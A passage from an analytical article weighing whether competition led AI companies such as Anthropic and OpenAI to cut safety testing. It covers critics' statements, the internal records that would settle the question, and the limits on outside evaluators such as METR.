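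Executives who ask for common limits while competing may be sincere, since a rule that binds all of them can leave each better off, but they give up little by asking until a law passes. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Critics who spoke to Mills thought the money at stake would always outweigh safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told her that researchers who help make the models more powerful "are doing something wrong". Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thought people could work out how to do that work safely.

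On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the company's dropped commitment to pause. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

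The critics are right that Anthropic's conduct is in tension with its warnings, and they are right about the text of the policy. These points do not establish that the company is less safe than its rivals. Critics could quote Anthropic's promise to pause and its reasons for dropping it because the company published both, while a company that never made such a promise had nothing to withdraw. The statement also does not identify a test that Anthropic skipped in order to be first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, so they probably don't agree on what a safe company would have done.

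### The records that would settle it

Process tracing worked for Apollo because historians could read what the managers wrote to one another, but the equivalent documents at AI companies are mostly private.

| Record | What it could establish | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans with dates, before and after changes | Whether a company shortened or dropped a test | Company staff |
| Messages in which leaders set or moved a launch date | Whether a rival's release, a speech or an investor moved it | The leaders and their staff |
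| Advice from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the decisions that followed | Whether leaders overruled their safety advisers | The group and OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports | How much danger it accepted, and how much rivals counted in the decision | Staff with regular clearance, the board and the trust that oversees the company |
| Reports of internal incidents | What the company knew when it released a model | Company staff, and METR for some at OpenAI |

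METR has probably come closest among outsiders to observing how AI companies make release decisions. OpenAI gave METR incident information and the model's unedited reasoning for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR didn't change its conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was also studying the model's abilities, not how OpenAI chose its launch date. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

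According to Ticong, Anthropic gave AISI internal security information and unreleased versions of models in 2025, but the purpose was to test safeguards. Under its current policy, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete Risk Report only when the report covers a model that could greatly speed up top research teams and the public version omits something important. It also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe how the comparison affected its decision. That report would be the best single document on whether competition had led Anthropic to accept more risk.

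A researcher with access to companies' test plans could separate the effect of competition from the effect of race rhetoric. Suppose companies planned 15 days of testing for every model, but tests lasted 8 days when a rival had just released something and 14 days otherwise. The six-day difference would suggest that competition shortened testing. To measure the effect of rhetoric, the researcher would compare launches that followed similar news about rivals and check whether tests were shorter when leaders had been telling staff about a race. Because each company has only a few major releases a year, the researcher would need records from several companies over several years. Nobody has published such a collection. Lawsuits may make some of these records public before anyone does, as Waymo's suit did with the messages in which Levandowski and Kalanick discussed winning.
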